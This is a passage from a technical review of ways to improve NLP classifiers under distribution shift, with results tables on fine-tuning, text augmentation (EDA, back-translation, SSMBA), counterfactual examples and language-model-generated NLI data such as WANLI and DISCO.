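| GPT-4o-mini, not fine-tuned | 85.0 | 64.8 | 83.0 |
| GPT-4o-mini, SNLI | 92.5 | 59.6 | 79.6 |
| GPT-4o-mini, SNLI plus simple generated examples | 92.5 | 58.8 | 83.3 |
| GPT-4o-mini, SNLI plus complex generated examples | 92.3 | 60.9 | 82.2 |
| Gemini-2.0-Flash, not fine-tuned | 82.4 | 76.9 | 79.2 |
| Gemini-2.0-Flash, SNLI | 92.6 | 65.9 | 81.4 |
| Gemini-2.0-Flash, SNLI plus simple generated examples | 92.5 | 64.4 | 83.6 |
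| Gemini-2.0-Flash, SNLI plus complex generated examples | 92.6 | 68.7 | 83.5 |

Fine-tuning raised accuracy on SNLI by 7.5 points for GPT-4o-mini and 10.2 for Gemini, but lowered it on the hard sets by 5.1 and 11.0 points. The hard sets somewhat exaggerate the loss for GPT-4o-mini, because the 70% threshold that defines them appears to apply to its accuracy after fine-tuning. On one hard set, for example, its accuracy fell from 77.0% to 66.0%. Averaged over all 11 sets, fine-tuning still lowered accuracy, by about 4.4 points for GPT-4o-mini and 5.0 for Gemini.

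Some of the loss could also come from a change in how the models answered. Before fine-tuning, they saw three examples in the prompt that included step-by-step reasoning. SNLI supplies only labels, so the fine-tuned models presumably answered without reasoning first. Fine-tuning did help on MNLI, where GPT-4o-mini rose from 84.6% to 86.9%.

Fine-tuning GPT-4o-mini on more SNLI data did not improve its out-of-distribution accuracy. As the training set grew from 5,000 to 20,000 examples, its accuracy rose from 92.2% to 92.8% on SNLI, barely changed on the hard sets, and fell from 81.0% to 79.2% on the standard sets.

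Earlier evidence on prompting and fine-tuning conflicts, as Stacey and colleagues note. Mosbach and colleagues found in 2023 that, for larger models, fine-tuning on 16 examples gave better out-of-distribution results than putting the same number in the prompt. This may be because 16 examples are too few to overwrite much of what a model learned in pretraining. On tasks such as reversing a stated relation, however, Lampinen and colleagues found in 2025 that models generalized better from information in context than from fine-tuning.

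Stacey and colleagues' remedies kept the total at 10,000 examples and replaced at most 500 for each of the three labels. The best method that used only human-labeled data worked as follows:

1. Fine-tune the model on 10,000 SNLI examples.
2. Run it on 10,000 other labeled examples and record how evenly it divides its probability among the three answers.
3. For each label, take the 500 examples on which it was least certain and swap them for randomly chosen examples with the same label.
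4. Fine-tune the original model again on the new set.

This raised GPT-4o-mini's accuracy on the hard sets from 59.6% to 61.1%. A repeat with 20 training runs instead of five gave a smaller but statistically significant gain of 0.9 points. The method needs the model's output probabilities, which Gemini's provider did not supply. It also selects examples with doubtful labels. One of the researchers disagreed with 24% of a sample of the selected labels, compared with 4% in ordinary SNLI data.

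The other approach replaced SNLI examples with ones the model wrote before it was fine-tuned. Short, simple examples from varied domains restored GPT-4o-mini's accuracy on the standard sets but slightly lowered it on the hard ones. Prompting for longer examples, in which the second sentence depends on several parts of the first text, raised accuracy on both the standard and hard sets for GPT-4o-mini and Gemini. It lowered the accuracy of Cohere's Command R on the hard sets by 1.2 points.

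Even in the best of these results, Gemini scores 8 points below its unmodified version on the hard sets. The gains also depend on how narrow the original data is. When Stacey and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on MNLI, which already covers several genres, complex generated examples still added 1.6 points on the hard sets but only 0.3 on the standard ones.

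## What text augmentation adds under natural shift

Stacey and colleagues swapped training examples one for one, but developers can also add altered copies of existing examples. Most text augmentation uses one of three operations. Word editing makes small random changes to the words, as in easy data augmentation (EDA), which Yuan and colleagues tested on BOSS. Back-translation machine-translates a sentence into another language and back, which usually produces a paraphrase. Masking and refilling hides some words and uses a language model such as BERT to predict replacements.

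Suppose the film-review classifier's training set contains "The ending was not convincing". A synonym edit might give "The ending was not persuasive", back-translation "The ending did not convince me", and refilling a masked word "The film was not convincing". Each copy keeps the negative label and gives the classifier another wording to learn from, which may help it with texts that are worded differently.

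Editing film reviews to create more training data can introduce label errors. For example, deleting "not" from "The ending was not convincing" reverses its meaning but leaves the negative label in place. The edited copies are also still film reviews. A thesaurus is unlikely to replace "is excellent" with "slaps", so the copies may lack the words that make tweets difficult for a model trained on reviews.

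### Smaller gains for models with more pretraining

Longpre, Wang and DuBois (2020), in *How Effective is Task-Agnostic Data Augmentation for Pretrained Transformers?*, tested word edits and back-translation on the base sizes of BERT, XLNet and RoBERTa. They used six datasets, including SST-2, MNLI and STS-B, with training sets ranging from 500 to several thousand examples. To improve the quality of the augmented examples, they required each synonym to be the same part of speech as the word it replaced. For back-translation, they translated each example into German, generated six English versions and kept the one that differed most from the original.

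The table shows how many points of accuracy augmentation added. The LSTM and ConvNet figures come from the EDA paper, which used only word edits and a partly different set of datasets. The other rows give the gain from the better of the two methods.

| Model | 500 training examples | 2,000 | Full set |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | +3.8 | +0.7 | +0.9 |
| ConvNet | +2.1 | +0.8 | +0.5 |
| BERT | +1.13 | +0.82 | +0.61 |
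| XLNet | +0.56 | +0.22 | −0.01 |
| RoBERTa | −0.14 | +0.02 | +0.03 |

All of these are ID scores, so they show whether augmentation makes up for a small training set, not whether it helps under shift. Even on ID data, the pretrained models gained little. BERT's gains depend heavily on MNLI and fall well below one point at every training-set size without it. Although augmentation had the advantage of twice as many tuning runs, ordinary training was still significantly better for RoBERTa in 28% of the comparisons.

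Longpre and colleagues suggest that pretraining already supplies the variety that augmentation is meant to add. Of the three transformers, BERT had the least pretraining and gained the most from augmentation, but the models differ in other ways too, so the ranking is only suggestive. Longpre and colleagues also collected film reviews that an LSTM classified correctly only with augmentation and that RoBERTa classified correctly without it. These reviews tended to use unusual words and sentence structures. A hundred of them contained 206 words that appeared nowhere else in the dataset, compared with an average of 116 for a hundred random reviews. RoBERTa had probably seen many of these words in pretraining.

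If this explanation is right, augmentation should help a pretrained model under shift only when the new domain is rare in its pretraining text and the altered examples contain something the model has not seen. Longpre and colleagues draw the same conclusion. They cite an earlier experiment in which back-translation did not help question-answering models generalize, and note that the training domains were mostly Wikipedia and other sources that BERT's pretraining covered well.

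### Word edits on out-of-distribution tests

Gokhale, Mishra and colleagues (2022), in *Generalized but not Robust?*, measured OOD scores directly and compared word edits with other ways of changing the training data. For NLI they fine-tuned RoBERTa on SNLI. For question answering they fine-tuned BERT on Natural Questions and scored exact match, the share of answers identical to the reference. They compared five kinds of training:

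- The original dataset alone.
- The original dataset plus an equal number of copies altered with EDA (for question answering, they edited only the questions).
- The original dataset plus other human-labeled datasets, which were MNLI for inference and five question-answering sets, including SQuAD and a set of news questions.
- The original dataset with a debiasing method that changes how the model learns.
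- A tenth of the original dataset, chosen by a filter called AFLite. For NLI, the filter trains simple classifiers on small samples and discards the examples they find easy, since these are the most likely to contain shortcuts.

On ten NLI test sets, the average score was 61.7% with SNLI alone, 63.1% with word edits, 63.3% with MNLI added and 65.8% after filtering. Filtering has the highest average, and word edits do about as well as adding a second dataset. Three of the ten test sets are the parts of HANS, the word-overlap test of McCoy and colleagues, and the comparison changes when they are separated from the other seven.

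| Training data | SNLI (ID) | HANS, average of three parts | Seven other NLI sets | Natural Questions (ID) | Six OOD question sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original only | 89.6 | 46.1 | 68.4 | 63.8 | 32.9 |
| Plus word edits | 87.2 | 50.7 | 68.5 | 63.8 | 32.4 |
| Plus other datasets | 87.8 | 50.8 | 68.7 | 65.1 | 42.7 |
| Debiasing | 81.8 | 51.2 | 68.6 | 64.6 | 34.3 |
| Filtered to 10% | 62.6 | 59.6 | 68.4 | 49.6 | 21.4 |

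Every method's gain on NLI comes almost entirely from HANS. No method changed the average score on the other seven sets by more than 0.3 points. Word edits may have helped on HANS because randomly changing words reduces the overlap between the two sentences of a pair while the label stays the same, which weakens word overlap as a shortcut. Longpre and colleagues offered a similar guess about BERT's unusual gain on MNLI. The other seven sets aren't good tests of natural shift either, because they probe particular skills, such as logic and word knowledge, or add distractions and noise to existing examples.

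The question-answering sets do involve a change in the kind of text, including biomedical articles, school textbooks and exam passages. There, word edits lowered the average score by half a point and reduced the score on five of the six sets. Adding real questions from other datasets raised the average by almost ten points and improved the score on every set. Filtering lowered the average by more than 11 points. Gokhale and colleagues conclude that more data improves OOD accuracy, whether it comes from new datasets or augmentation, but the question-answering results support this only for new datasets. The added datasets contributed more examples as well as more domains, so the gain cannot be credited to diversity alone.

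They also tested adversarial robustness by altering the ID test inputs with six standard kinds of edit. On SNLI, average accuracy on altered inputs was 79.7% for ordinary training, 80.0% with word edits or MNLI added, and 64.3% after filtering. The small average gain from word edits combines larger gains and losses on particular kinds of edit. On inputs altered by EDA, the kind of edit it was trained on, the augmented model scored 74.1%, compared with 72.0% for the ordinary model. On inputs with swapped characters, it scored 77.7%, compared with 81.3%.

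These results agree with those for EDA on BOSS. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models*, a survey by Yang, Han and colleagues (2026), also reports that simple edits such as EDA lower large language models' performance on most tasks, but it relies on BOSS in this area and may not add independent evidence.

### Refilling masked words

Random word edits often produce sentences that nobody would write. Ng, Cho and Ghassemi (2020), in *SSMBA*, tried to avoid this by having a pretrained model repair the damage. Their method for classification works as follows:

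1. Train a classifier on the original labeled examples, to serve as a teacher.
2. Select a share of the words in each training text. Hide 80% of the selected words, replace 10% with random words and leave 10% as they are.
3. Have a pretrained model, RoBERTa Base, predict a word for each selected position, and draw the new words at random according to its predictions. Repeat until there are five new versions of each text.
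4. Give each new text either the original label or the teacher's prediction, whichever works better on held-out ID data. The teacher helps when refilling has changed the meaning, for example when "a disappointment" has become "a triumph".
5. Train a new model on the original and new examples together.

Ng and colleagues trained separate models on each domain and tested them on the others. The sentiment data covered Amazon product categories, Yelp cuisines, and SST-2 paired with IMDb. They scored translation with BLEU, which measures overlap with a reference translation from 0 to 100. The table gives scores without and with SSMBA.

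| Task and model | ID score | OOD score |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, LSTM | 70.2 → 71.0 | 66.2 → 67.3 |
| Sentiment, ConvNet | 71.7 → 72.1 | 67.6 → 68.3 |
| MNLI across genres, RoBERTa | 84.3 → 85.7 | 80.6 → 82.4 |
| ANLI (inference pairs written to fool models), RoBERTa | 42.5 → 48.5 | 43.8 → 43.8 |
| German to English, medical texts to other domains, transformer | 57.0 → 54.9 | 10.2 → 10.7 |
| German to Romansh, official texts to blogs, transformer | 51.5 → 52.0 | 12.2 → 14.7 |

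SSMBA is the strongest evidence for general-purpose text augmentation because it never lowered the average OOD score. The other methods were less consistent. On sentiment, EDA lowered average OOD accuracy by 2.6 points for the LSTM and 2.0 for the ConvNet, while back-translation raised it by less than half a point for both models.

The sentiment models had no pretraining, not even word vectors, so SSMBA gave them some of what RoBERTa had learned about language through the rewritten examples. Ordinary pretraining appears to transfer far more. On SST-2 and IMDb, Ng and colleagues' LSTM averaged 71.9% OOD, or 73.2% with SSMBA. On the same two datasets, Hendrycks and colleagues' LSTM, trained on GloVe vectors, averaged 81.0%, and BERT Base averaged 87.6%. The two studies prepared their data differently, but their LSTMs had similar ID scores, so the difference in setup is unlikely to explain the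 nine-point OOD gap between the LSTMs without SSMBA.

Only the NLI rows involve a pretrained classifier. SSMBA's 1.8-point gain on MNLI is statistically significant, while back-translation, the next best method there, added only 0.4 points. The gain is somewhat surprising because Ng and colleagues used RoBERTa Base both to refill the words and as the model they fine-tuned, so the new wording drew on what the classifier already had from pretraining. Most of the gain looks like a general improvement rather than extra resistance to shift. On the logit scale, the ID score rose by 0.11 and the OOD score by 0.12, about as expected for a model moving along an ordinary trend line. The gain would still be useful to a developer. On ANLI, SSMBA added six points ID and none OOD.

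In their ablations, Ng and colleagues varied one setting at a time, using a ConvNet trained on reviews of baby clothing. The size of the model that refilled the corrupted words hardly mattered. A distilled RoBERTa with 82 million parameters gave a gain of 0.73 points, and RoBERTa Large, with 355 million, gave 0.78. Corrupting 45% of the words worked best, but corrupting 95% still did better than no augmentation. Almost nothing of the original review survives at 95%, so the student is learning from new text written by the model and labeled by the teacher, and the gain can hardly come from paraphrasing. On natural language inference, heavy corruption pushed scores below the baseline, presumably because the label depends on the exact relation between two sentences.

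### Augmentation for a known difference

The operations above don't account for where people will use the model. If developers know how the text there will differ from the training data, they can add similar text to it. Aluguvelly (2026) did this for informal writing in *When Informal Text Breaks NLI*. The study fine-tuned ELECTRA-small (14 million parameters) and RoBERTa Large on SNLI and on MNLI, then altered the test pairs in three ways. It replaced formal words with slang ("friend" with "homie"), replaced common nouns and verbs with emoji, and added a filler expression such as "no cap" or "deadass" to the end of the second sentence.

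Slang lowered accuracy by at most 1.1 points. Emoji and fillers lowered it more, and Aluguvelly compared three remedies. Augmentation added an informal copy of each training example with 50% probability. Preprocessing left training unchanged and used the same word lists in reverse to convert test text back to formal English before passing it to the model. The third combined the two. The table shows accuracy on SNLI.

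| Model and remedy | Original text | Emoji | Fillers | All three changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ELECTRA, none | 89.1 | 80.9 | 80.2 | 75.9 |
| ELECTRA, augmentation | 89.4 | 84.7 | 89.4 | 84.5 |
| ELECTRA, preprocessing | 89.1 | 88.7 | 82.4 | 84.4 |
| ELECTRA, both | 89.2 | 89.0 | 89.3 | 88.9 |
| RoBERTa, none | 93.1 | 85.1 | 89.8 | 82.1 |
| RoBERTa, augmentation | 92.9 | 92.7 | 92.9 | 92.8 |
| RoBERTa, preprocessing | 93.0 | 92.7 | 90.6 | 91.0 |
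| RoBERTa, both | 93.0 | 92.9 | 92.9 | 92.9 |

Augmentation restored nearly all the accuracy lost to fillers. The models could process fillers but had not seen them in an inference task, and ELECTRA tended to predict contradiction when they appeared. Training on a few hundred thousand altered copies taught it to ignore them. RoBERTa lost much less accuracy to fillers before augmentation, perhaps because it saw more casual text in pretraining.

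Augmentation could not fully fix ELECTRA's trouble with emoji, because the emoji are lost before the text reaches the model. ELECTRA's tokenizer, the program that splits text into pieces from a fixed vocabulary, has no entries for the emoji and replaces them all with one marker for unknown text. This removed at least one word from 93.6% of the emoji examples, and training cannot recover the missing words. RoBERTa's tokenizer breaks emoji into smaller pieces without discarding them, and augmentation alone brought its accuracy on SNLI back to 92.7%, level with preprocessing. That result doesn't support Aluguvelly's conclusion that preprocessing suits emoji better than augmentation for both models.

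These are large gains for a method that takes few resources, but the conditions suited it unusually well. The test edits came from the same rules and word lists as the training edits, so the experiment shows that a model can learn to handle the kinds of edits it was trained on. In practice, people writing informally use emoji more freely and keep inventing new fillers. Aluguvelly also altered the test text as heavily as his rules allowed, and he regards the measured losses as an upper limit.

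He also ran GPT-4o-mini zero-shot on the same tests. It scored 81.6% on SNLI with all three changes, which was higher than the untreated ELECTRA but lower than the ELECTRA with both remedies. The second comparison favors ELECTRA, because GPT-4o-mini was not given the preprocessed text.

### Augmentation during pretraining

If pretraining supplies the variety that augmentation is meant to add, augmentation may matter more when there is too little text for pretraining. In *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied this case by pretraining a model with 150 million parameters on many passes over 75 million tokens of web text, about a fortieth of what a common guideline recommends for a model of that size. With ordinary training, the loss on held-out text was lowest on the 16th pass and then rose as the model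 began to memorize.

They tried altering the text afresh on each pass:

- Replace some of the input tokens with random ones, or hide them, while still asking the model to predict the original text.
- Reverse the order of the tokens in half of the sequences, so that the model predicts from right to left.
- Move the middle of a passage to the end and have the model fill the gap.
- Ask the model to predict a token a few places ahead, though usually still the next one.

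Replacing 15% of the tokens with random ones was the most effective single method, lowering the minimum loss from 4.015 to 3.841. Masking the same share lowered it to 3.910. Filling in the middle gave a slightly lower minimum than ordinary training but did not delay overfitting. Some methods interfered with each other when combined. Random replacement at 15% together with predicting tokens further ahead gave 3.995, hardly better than no augmentation, perhaps because the random tokens corrupted the nearby context needed for the harder prediction. The best result, 3.805, came from combining random replacement at 5% with predicting further ahead and reversed text.

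After a final phase with a falling learning rate, the best combination had a loss of 3.792, compared with 4.000 for ordinary training. The loss is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gives to the correct next token, so the typical p was about 2.3% with the best combination and 1.8% with ordinary training.

Chen and colleagues did not test natural shift. Their held-out text came from another part of the same web corpus, so the loss on it measures in-distribution performance. They also tested the models zero-shot on five benchmarks of common sense and school science. The ordinarily trained model averaged 41.0% and the augmented models averaged between 41.2% and 43.3%, while guessing would average about 40%. On one of the five, a test of everyday physical reasoning, six of the seven augmented models did worse than the ordinary one.

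## Training data written by language models

Developers who replace words or paraphrase sentences try to keep each example's label the same, but a counterfactual example comes from the smallest edit that makes a different label correct. Suppose the film-review classifier's training set contains "A wonderful film, thanks to the director", labeled positive. Its counterfactual might be "A dreadful film, thanks to the director", labeled negative. Only the word that should determine the label has changed, and "thanks to the director" now appears once with each label, so that phrase no longer predicts the label.

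Language models can write such examples, and entirely new ones, in large numbers. People wrote such examples first, and theirs are a useful baseline because their effect cannot be attributed to a language model's pretraining.

### Counterfactual examples written by people

For *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019) paid crowdworkers to reverse the sentiment of about 2,500 IMDb reviews while keeping them coherent and changing nothing else. One worker changed "thoroughly captivating" to "thoroughly mind numbing" in a review of a thriller, and another changed a rating from 3 stars to 8. Each edit took about five minutes and cost 65 cents.

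The researchers then trained classifiers on 1,707 original reviews plus their edited versions, and compared them with classifiers trained on the same total number of unedited reviews. Each cell in the table gives accuracy first for training on unedited reviews, then for training that included the counterfactual ones. The first LSTM had no pretraining, and the second used ELMo's pretrained word representations.

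| Model | IMDb (ID) | Amazon | Twitter | Yelp | Average OOD gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, no pretraining | 80.4 → 81.5 | 65.9 → 82.7 | 55.3 → 68.7 | 78.0 → 86.2 | +12.8 |
| LSTM on ELMo | 82.4 → 85.0 | 79.1 → 78.4 | 69.5 → 70.0 | 82.0 → 87.2 | +1.7 |
| BERT Base | 90.2 → 88.5 | 80.0 → 85.1 | 79.3 → 82.9 | 85.3 → 89.4 | +4.3 |

The Twitter column tests almost exactly the film-review classifier's problem. BERT's accuracy rose there and on the other two sets but fell on IMDb, so a general improvement along the ordinary trend line can't explain the gains. BERT still gained only a third as much as the LSTM without pretraining. All of these classifiers had about 3,400 training examples, so the results don't show whether the edits would help a developer who already has 20,000 labeled reviews.

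Kaushik and colleagues also collected counterfactual sentence pairs for SNLI, but they tested their models only on SNLI and on other edited pairs. In *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data*, Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020) tested generalization to MNLI, which covers genres that SNLI lacks. They fine-tuned RoBERTa Base on three training sets: the 8,300 counterfactual pairs (which include 1,700 original seeds), random SNLI samples of the same size, and the seeds alone. On MNLI, training on the counterfactual pairs worked better than training on the seeds alone but no better than training on ordinary SNLI examples.

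One likely reason is repetition. An edited pair reuses most of its seed's words, so the counterfactual set contained 42,500 distinct four-word sequences, compared with 60,200 in the ordinary sample. On one diagnostic set, made by adding "and false is not true" to the second sentence of MNLI pairs, counterfactual training also gave lower accuracy than training on the 1,700 seeds alone. Huang and colleagues see no obvious reason to pay for edits as training data if an edit takes a worker as long as a new example, as earlier research had suggested.

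### Edits that cover only some of the useful features

Joshi and He (2021), in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, explain the mixed results with a linear model. Each example has useful features, whose relation to the label always holds, and spurious ones, whose relation to the label may change. In the original data, both kinds have positive average values for the label +1 and negative ones for −1. A perfect edit to flip the label reverses the useful features and leaves the spurious ones unchanged. Once the edited examples are added, half of the examples labeled +1 have the spurious values typical of +1 and half have those typical of −1. These values average to zero, so the best-fitting model gives the spurious features no weight.

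The same arithmetic applies to any useful feature that the editors do not change. For example, a premise might describe a woman whose two children are eating pizza, with the second sentence "The two children near the lady are eating something". If editors always create the contradiction by changing "eating" to "drinking", the word "two" appears equally often with both labels, so the model learns to ignore numbers and fails on a pair in which "two" has become "three".

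Joshi and He prove that such incomplete edits can be worse than none. They measure error as the mean squared difference from an ideal model that uses every useful feature and no spurious one. If the useful and spurious features are equally informative in training and all variances are 1, the paper's formulas give an error of 0.17 without counterfactual examples, zero if the edits cover every useful feature, and 0.33 if the edited features carry only a fifth of the useful signal.

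Their experiments with RoBERTa show the same problem. A model trained on SNLI pairs whose edits only inserted words scored 79.3% on other insertions, but 67.8% on pairs with a replaced word and 55.0% on pairs with a changed negation. A model trained on the same number of ordinary SNLI pairs scored 74.9%, 75.2% and 69.3% on the same three tests. Adding more types of edit while keeping the number of examples fixed raised accuracy on MNLI. Collecting more edits from crowdworkers helped much less, presumably because the workers kept making the same kinds of edit.

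Counterfactual edits also made existing shortcuts worse. Adding "not" is a quick way to create a contradiction, and negation was more strongly associated with contradiction in the edited data than in SNLI. On MNLI pairs that contain a negation but are not contradictions, accuracy was 63.3% after training on ordinary data and 55.7% after training on counterfactual data.

Pretraining reduced the benefit here too. Counterfactual data raised BERT's accuracy on MNLI from 59.7% to 60.2%, which is within the variation between runs, and lowered RoBERTa's from 73.8% to 70.0%. The method may work better for sentiment analysis because editing a review usually changes many expressions of opinion at once, while editing an inference pair may change one word.

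Larger edits might work better than minimal ones if minimal edits are too uniform. In *NeuroCounterfactuals*, Howard, Singer and colleagues (2022) used a language model to rewrite reviews more loosely towards the opposite sentiment. They report that training on the rewritten reviews improved sentiment accuracy both in and out of domain, in some settings more than training on human-written counterfactuals did.

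### From a seed to a finished example

Generating training data with a language model usually involves choosing seed examples or a known bias to correct, generating new text, labeling it, filtering out the bad examples and training a classifier on the rest. Liu, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2022) used this approach in *WANLI*, named after the dataset they produced. It starts from MNLI and uses GPT-3, a large language model that OpenAI released in 2020. One of their examples went through these steps:

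1. **Seed.** They fine-tuned RoBERTa Large on MNLI for five passes and recorded its probability for the correct label after each pass. The quarter of examples on which that probability varied most became the seeds. One seed's first sentence gives a "5 percent probability" that each part is free of defects, and its second gives each part a 95 percent chance of having one.
2. **Generation.** They found the four MNLI examples with the same label that RoBERTa represented most similarly, placed all five in a prompt and asked GPT-3 for more of the same kind. GPT-3 wrote "1 percent of the seats were vacant" and, as the second sentence, "99 percent of the seats were occupied".
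3. **Filtering.** They discarded obvious failures, such as pairs of identical sentences, and kept the half of the remainder on which RoBERTa was least settled.
4. **Labeling.** Two crowdworkers labeled each surviving pair, and could revise or discard it. The label for the pair about seats was that the second sentence follows from the first.

The third step needs a measure that works on unlabeled text. For each of the three labels, Liu and colleagues computed the standard deviation of the probabilities RoBERTa gave it after each of the five passes, and they used the largest of the three standard deviations. If the probabilities for one label were 0.3, 0.8, 0.4, 0.9 and 0.6, the standard deviation would be 0.23. If they stayed between 0.95 and 0.98, it would be about 0.01, and the pair would probably be dropped as too easy. The measure favors counterexamples to shortcuts, which take more passes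 to learn, as Tu and colleagues found with word overlap.

GPT-3 produced 372,404 pairs, of which 107,885 reached the final dataset. Workers revised fewer than 4% of those. At the published pay rates, each finished example cost about 27 cents, not counting the researchers' time.

Wu, Gardner and colleagues (2022), in *Generating Data to Mitigate Spurious Correlations in Natural Language Inference Datasets*, started from known biases instead of seeds. They listed features that should not reveal the label, such as single words, sentence length and word overlap, and measured how strongly each was tied to each label:

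z = (p − 1/3) / √((1/3 × 2/3) / n)

Here n is the number of examples with the feature and p is the share of them with a given label. If the three labels are equally common, p should be about 1/3. If "sleeping" appeared in 900 pairs and 450 of them were contradictions, p would be 0.5 and z would be 10.6, far more than chance would produce.

The generator was GPT-2 Large, fine-tuned on SNLI or MNLI to write a premise, a label and a second sentence. RoBERTa Large, trained on the same dataset, removed pairs if it had low confidence in their label, and a further filter removed pairs containing the features with the highest z. At first this filter would have rejected about 85% of the pairs generated from SNLI, because GPT-2 had learned SNLI's biases along with its style. Adding those pairs unfiltered would have strengthened the shortcuts. Before generating the final data, the researchers therefore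 trained the generator further to avoid biased features.

Chen, Gao and colleagues (2022), in *DISCO*, automated counterfactual editing. They split the premise of an SNLI pair into phrases, blanked out one phrase at a time, and asked a later version of GPT-3 to fill the gap so that a chosen new label became correct. A teacher model then checked each result. The teacher was DeBERTa, a later relative of BERT fine-tuned for inference, and the check was how far its probability for the new label rose:

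rise = p(new label | edited premise, second sentence) − p(new label | original premise, second sentence)

If the teacher gave "contradiction" a probability of 0.04 before the edit and 0.91 after it, the rise of 0.87 would make the pair a good candidate to keep.

### Accuracy on other inference data

Liu and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa Large on MNLI, on WANLI, and on a mixture in which WANLI replaced about a quarter of MNLI. The table gives accuracy on MNLI and on five of the eight OOD test sets, along with the average over all eight. FEVER-NLI pairs Wikipedia passages with claims to check, and NQ-NLI turns search queries and candidate answers into statements. QNLI asks whether a sentence answers a question. HANS tests whether a model relies on word overlap, and ANLI contains pairs written to fool models.

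| Training data | MNLI (ID) | FEVER-NLI | NQ-NLI | QNLI | HANS | ANLI | Average of eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI, 393,000 pairs | 90.3 | 68.3 | 62.3 | 52.7 | 78.1 | 32.4 | 60.4 |
| Mixture, 393,000 pairs | 89.6 | 71.1 | 62.9 | 77.0 | 83.1 | 36.5 | 67.5 |
| WANLI, 103,000 pairs | 80.2 | 70.1 | 64.2 | 81.4 | 89.3 | 41.1 | 71.4 |

The middle row is the fairest test because the amount of data stays the same. The average OOD gain there is 7 points, and the loss on MNLI is less than one point. Training on WANLI alone does even better out of distribution but loses 10 points on MNLI, so it is a poor choice for a developer whose texts look like MNLI's.

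The gains differ greatly between kinds of test. WANLI alone added 1.8 points on each of FEVER-NLI and NQ-NLI, which resemble natural shifts in source and genre. Much of the average gain comes from QNLI, where the MNLI model was close to guessing between two answers, probably because its training pairs rarely had a question as the second sentence. RoBERTa had helped select the data, but T5-base, which played no part in building the dataset, also improved, by 4 points on a set of linguistic diagnostics, 10 on HANS and 8 on ANLI.

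DISCO's gains were smaller under a more modest shift. RoBERTa Large trained on 100,000 SNLI pairs averaged 76.8% on QNLI and two difficult portions of MNLI. Adding DISCO's data raised the average to 79.5%, while adding human-written counterfactuals raised it only to 76.9%. However, DISCO added about eight times as many examples as the human set. Its data also appear to include the SNLI pairs used as seeds, which Chen and colleagues chose because they were ambiguous, so some of the gain may come from better selection of SNLI pairs.

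With DISCO, the unweighted average score on seven diagnostic tests of shortcuts, logic and noise rose from 74.8% to 79.9%. Chen and colleagues report a larger gain of 6.5 points, presumably because they averaged differently.

Wu and colleagues tested mainly for shortcuts, so their results provide little evidence about domain or genre, but they can be used to compare generated data with simpler augmentation methods. On seven tests for shortcuts, BERT Base trained on MNLI averaged 71.2%. The average was 71.8% with synonym substitution, 72.6% with refilled masked words, 73.3% with back-translation, and between 74.3% and 75.4% with the three versions of the generated data.

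### Wrong labels and the generator's own biases

Crowdworkers who checked a sample of DISCO's data agreed with the intended label 83.1% of the time, compared with 82.6% for human-written counterfactuals, so roughly one label in six was doubtful in both sets. The main weakness of the generated data was in turning neutral pairs into contradictions, where the intended label was right 76.2% of the time for GPT-3, compared with 86.1% for people.

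The seed examples for WANLI had equal numbers of each label, but after human labeling only 15% of the finished pairs were contradictions. Liu and colleagues suggest that GPT-3 has difficulty reproducing contradictions because its pretraining text consists mostly of sentences that agree with one another. Without the human labels, many pairs generated from contradiction seeds would have been mislabeled as contradictions in the training set, and a classifier could have learned this systematic error.

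Generated text can also lack variety. In more than a fifth of the pairs GPT-3 wrote for WANLI, the two sentences were identical. In the finished dataset, 46% of the places named were in the United States, compared with 26% in MNLI. A classifier trained on such data may do worse on texts about other countries, but none of the test sets would measure this.

DISCO's edits were much more varied than the human ones. Self-BLEU, which measures how much the examples in a set resemble each other, was 0.23 for DISCO's edits and 0.79 for the human edits. This matters because Joshi and He attributed the failure of human edits to their lack of variety.

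Filters catch only the biases that people thought to look for. A classifier that saw only the second sentence of each WANLI pair was right 41.6% of the time, compared with about 33% for guessing. That is lower than MNLI's 49.6%, but the second sentence still helps predict the label, and the words tied to particular labels are mostly new ones, such as "second" and "was". Filtering with a teacher model has a similar limit. DISCO keeps an edit when DeBERTa agrees with it, so where DeBERTa is consistently wrong, the student learns the mistake.

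### How much of the gain comes from the generator's pretraining

The shortage of contradictions shows that a generator can pass on a tendency from its pretraining, and it should pass on useful knowledge in the same way. OpenAI pretrained GPT-3 on far more text than Facebook used for RoBERTa. When GPT-3 writes a pair about vacant seats or a braking car, it draws on that text, and a classifier fine-tuned on the pair learns from the text indirectly. Gains from generated data therefore come partly from the generator's pretraining.

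If this is right, generated data should help less when the classifier has had more pretraining. Wu and colleagues trained four classifiers on the same augmented version of MNLI. The table shows how many points each gained over training on plain MNLI. MNLI-hard contains pairs that a model cannot solve from the second sentence alone.

| Classifier | HANS | MNLI-hard | Average of the diagnostic tests |
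|---|---|---|---|
| BERT Base | +8.2 | +2.6 | +3.1 |
| RoBERTa Base | +5.0 | +1.4 | +2.3 |
| RoBERTa Large | +2.9 | +0.3 | +0.9 |
| ALBERT, largest version | +2.7 | 0.0 | +1.3 |

The stronger models' higher starting scores don't explain their smaller gains. On the logit scale, the HANS gain still falls from 0.34 for BERT Base to 0.16 for ALBERT, although the BERT figure is imprecise because its score varied by about six points between training runs. Kaushik and colleagues' human-written counterfactuals also helped BERT much less than an LSTM without pretraining. A shrinking gain therefore shows that augmentation and pretraining overlap, but not that the augmentation came from pretraining.

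Some of the gain must have other sources. GPT-2 had less pretraining text than RoBERTa, so it can hardly have added much to RoBERTa's knowledge of language. The improvement in Wu and colleagues' RoBERTa models more likely came from the z filter, which applied the researchers' list of features that should not affect the label. Pretraining would not have provided that information. In WANLI, crowdworkers supplied the labels. Liu and colleagues argue that GPT-3 only had to copy a pattern of reasoning, without understanding the inference task, so its contribution would be varied text.

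Three comparisons would help separate these sources. The table shows the expected result of each if the gain came mainly from the generator's pretraining, and if it came mainly from the choice of seeds, the filters and the human labels.

| Comparison | Mainly the generator's pretraining | Mainly selection, filters and labels |
|---|---|---|
| Give the test questions directly to the generator | The generator matches or beats the classifier trained on its data | The generator does worse than that classifier |
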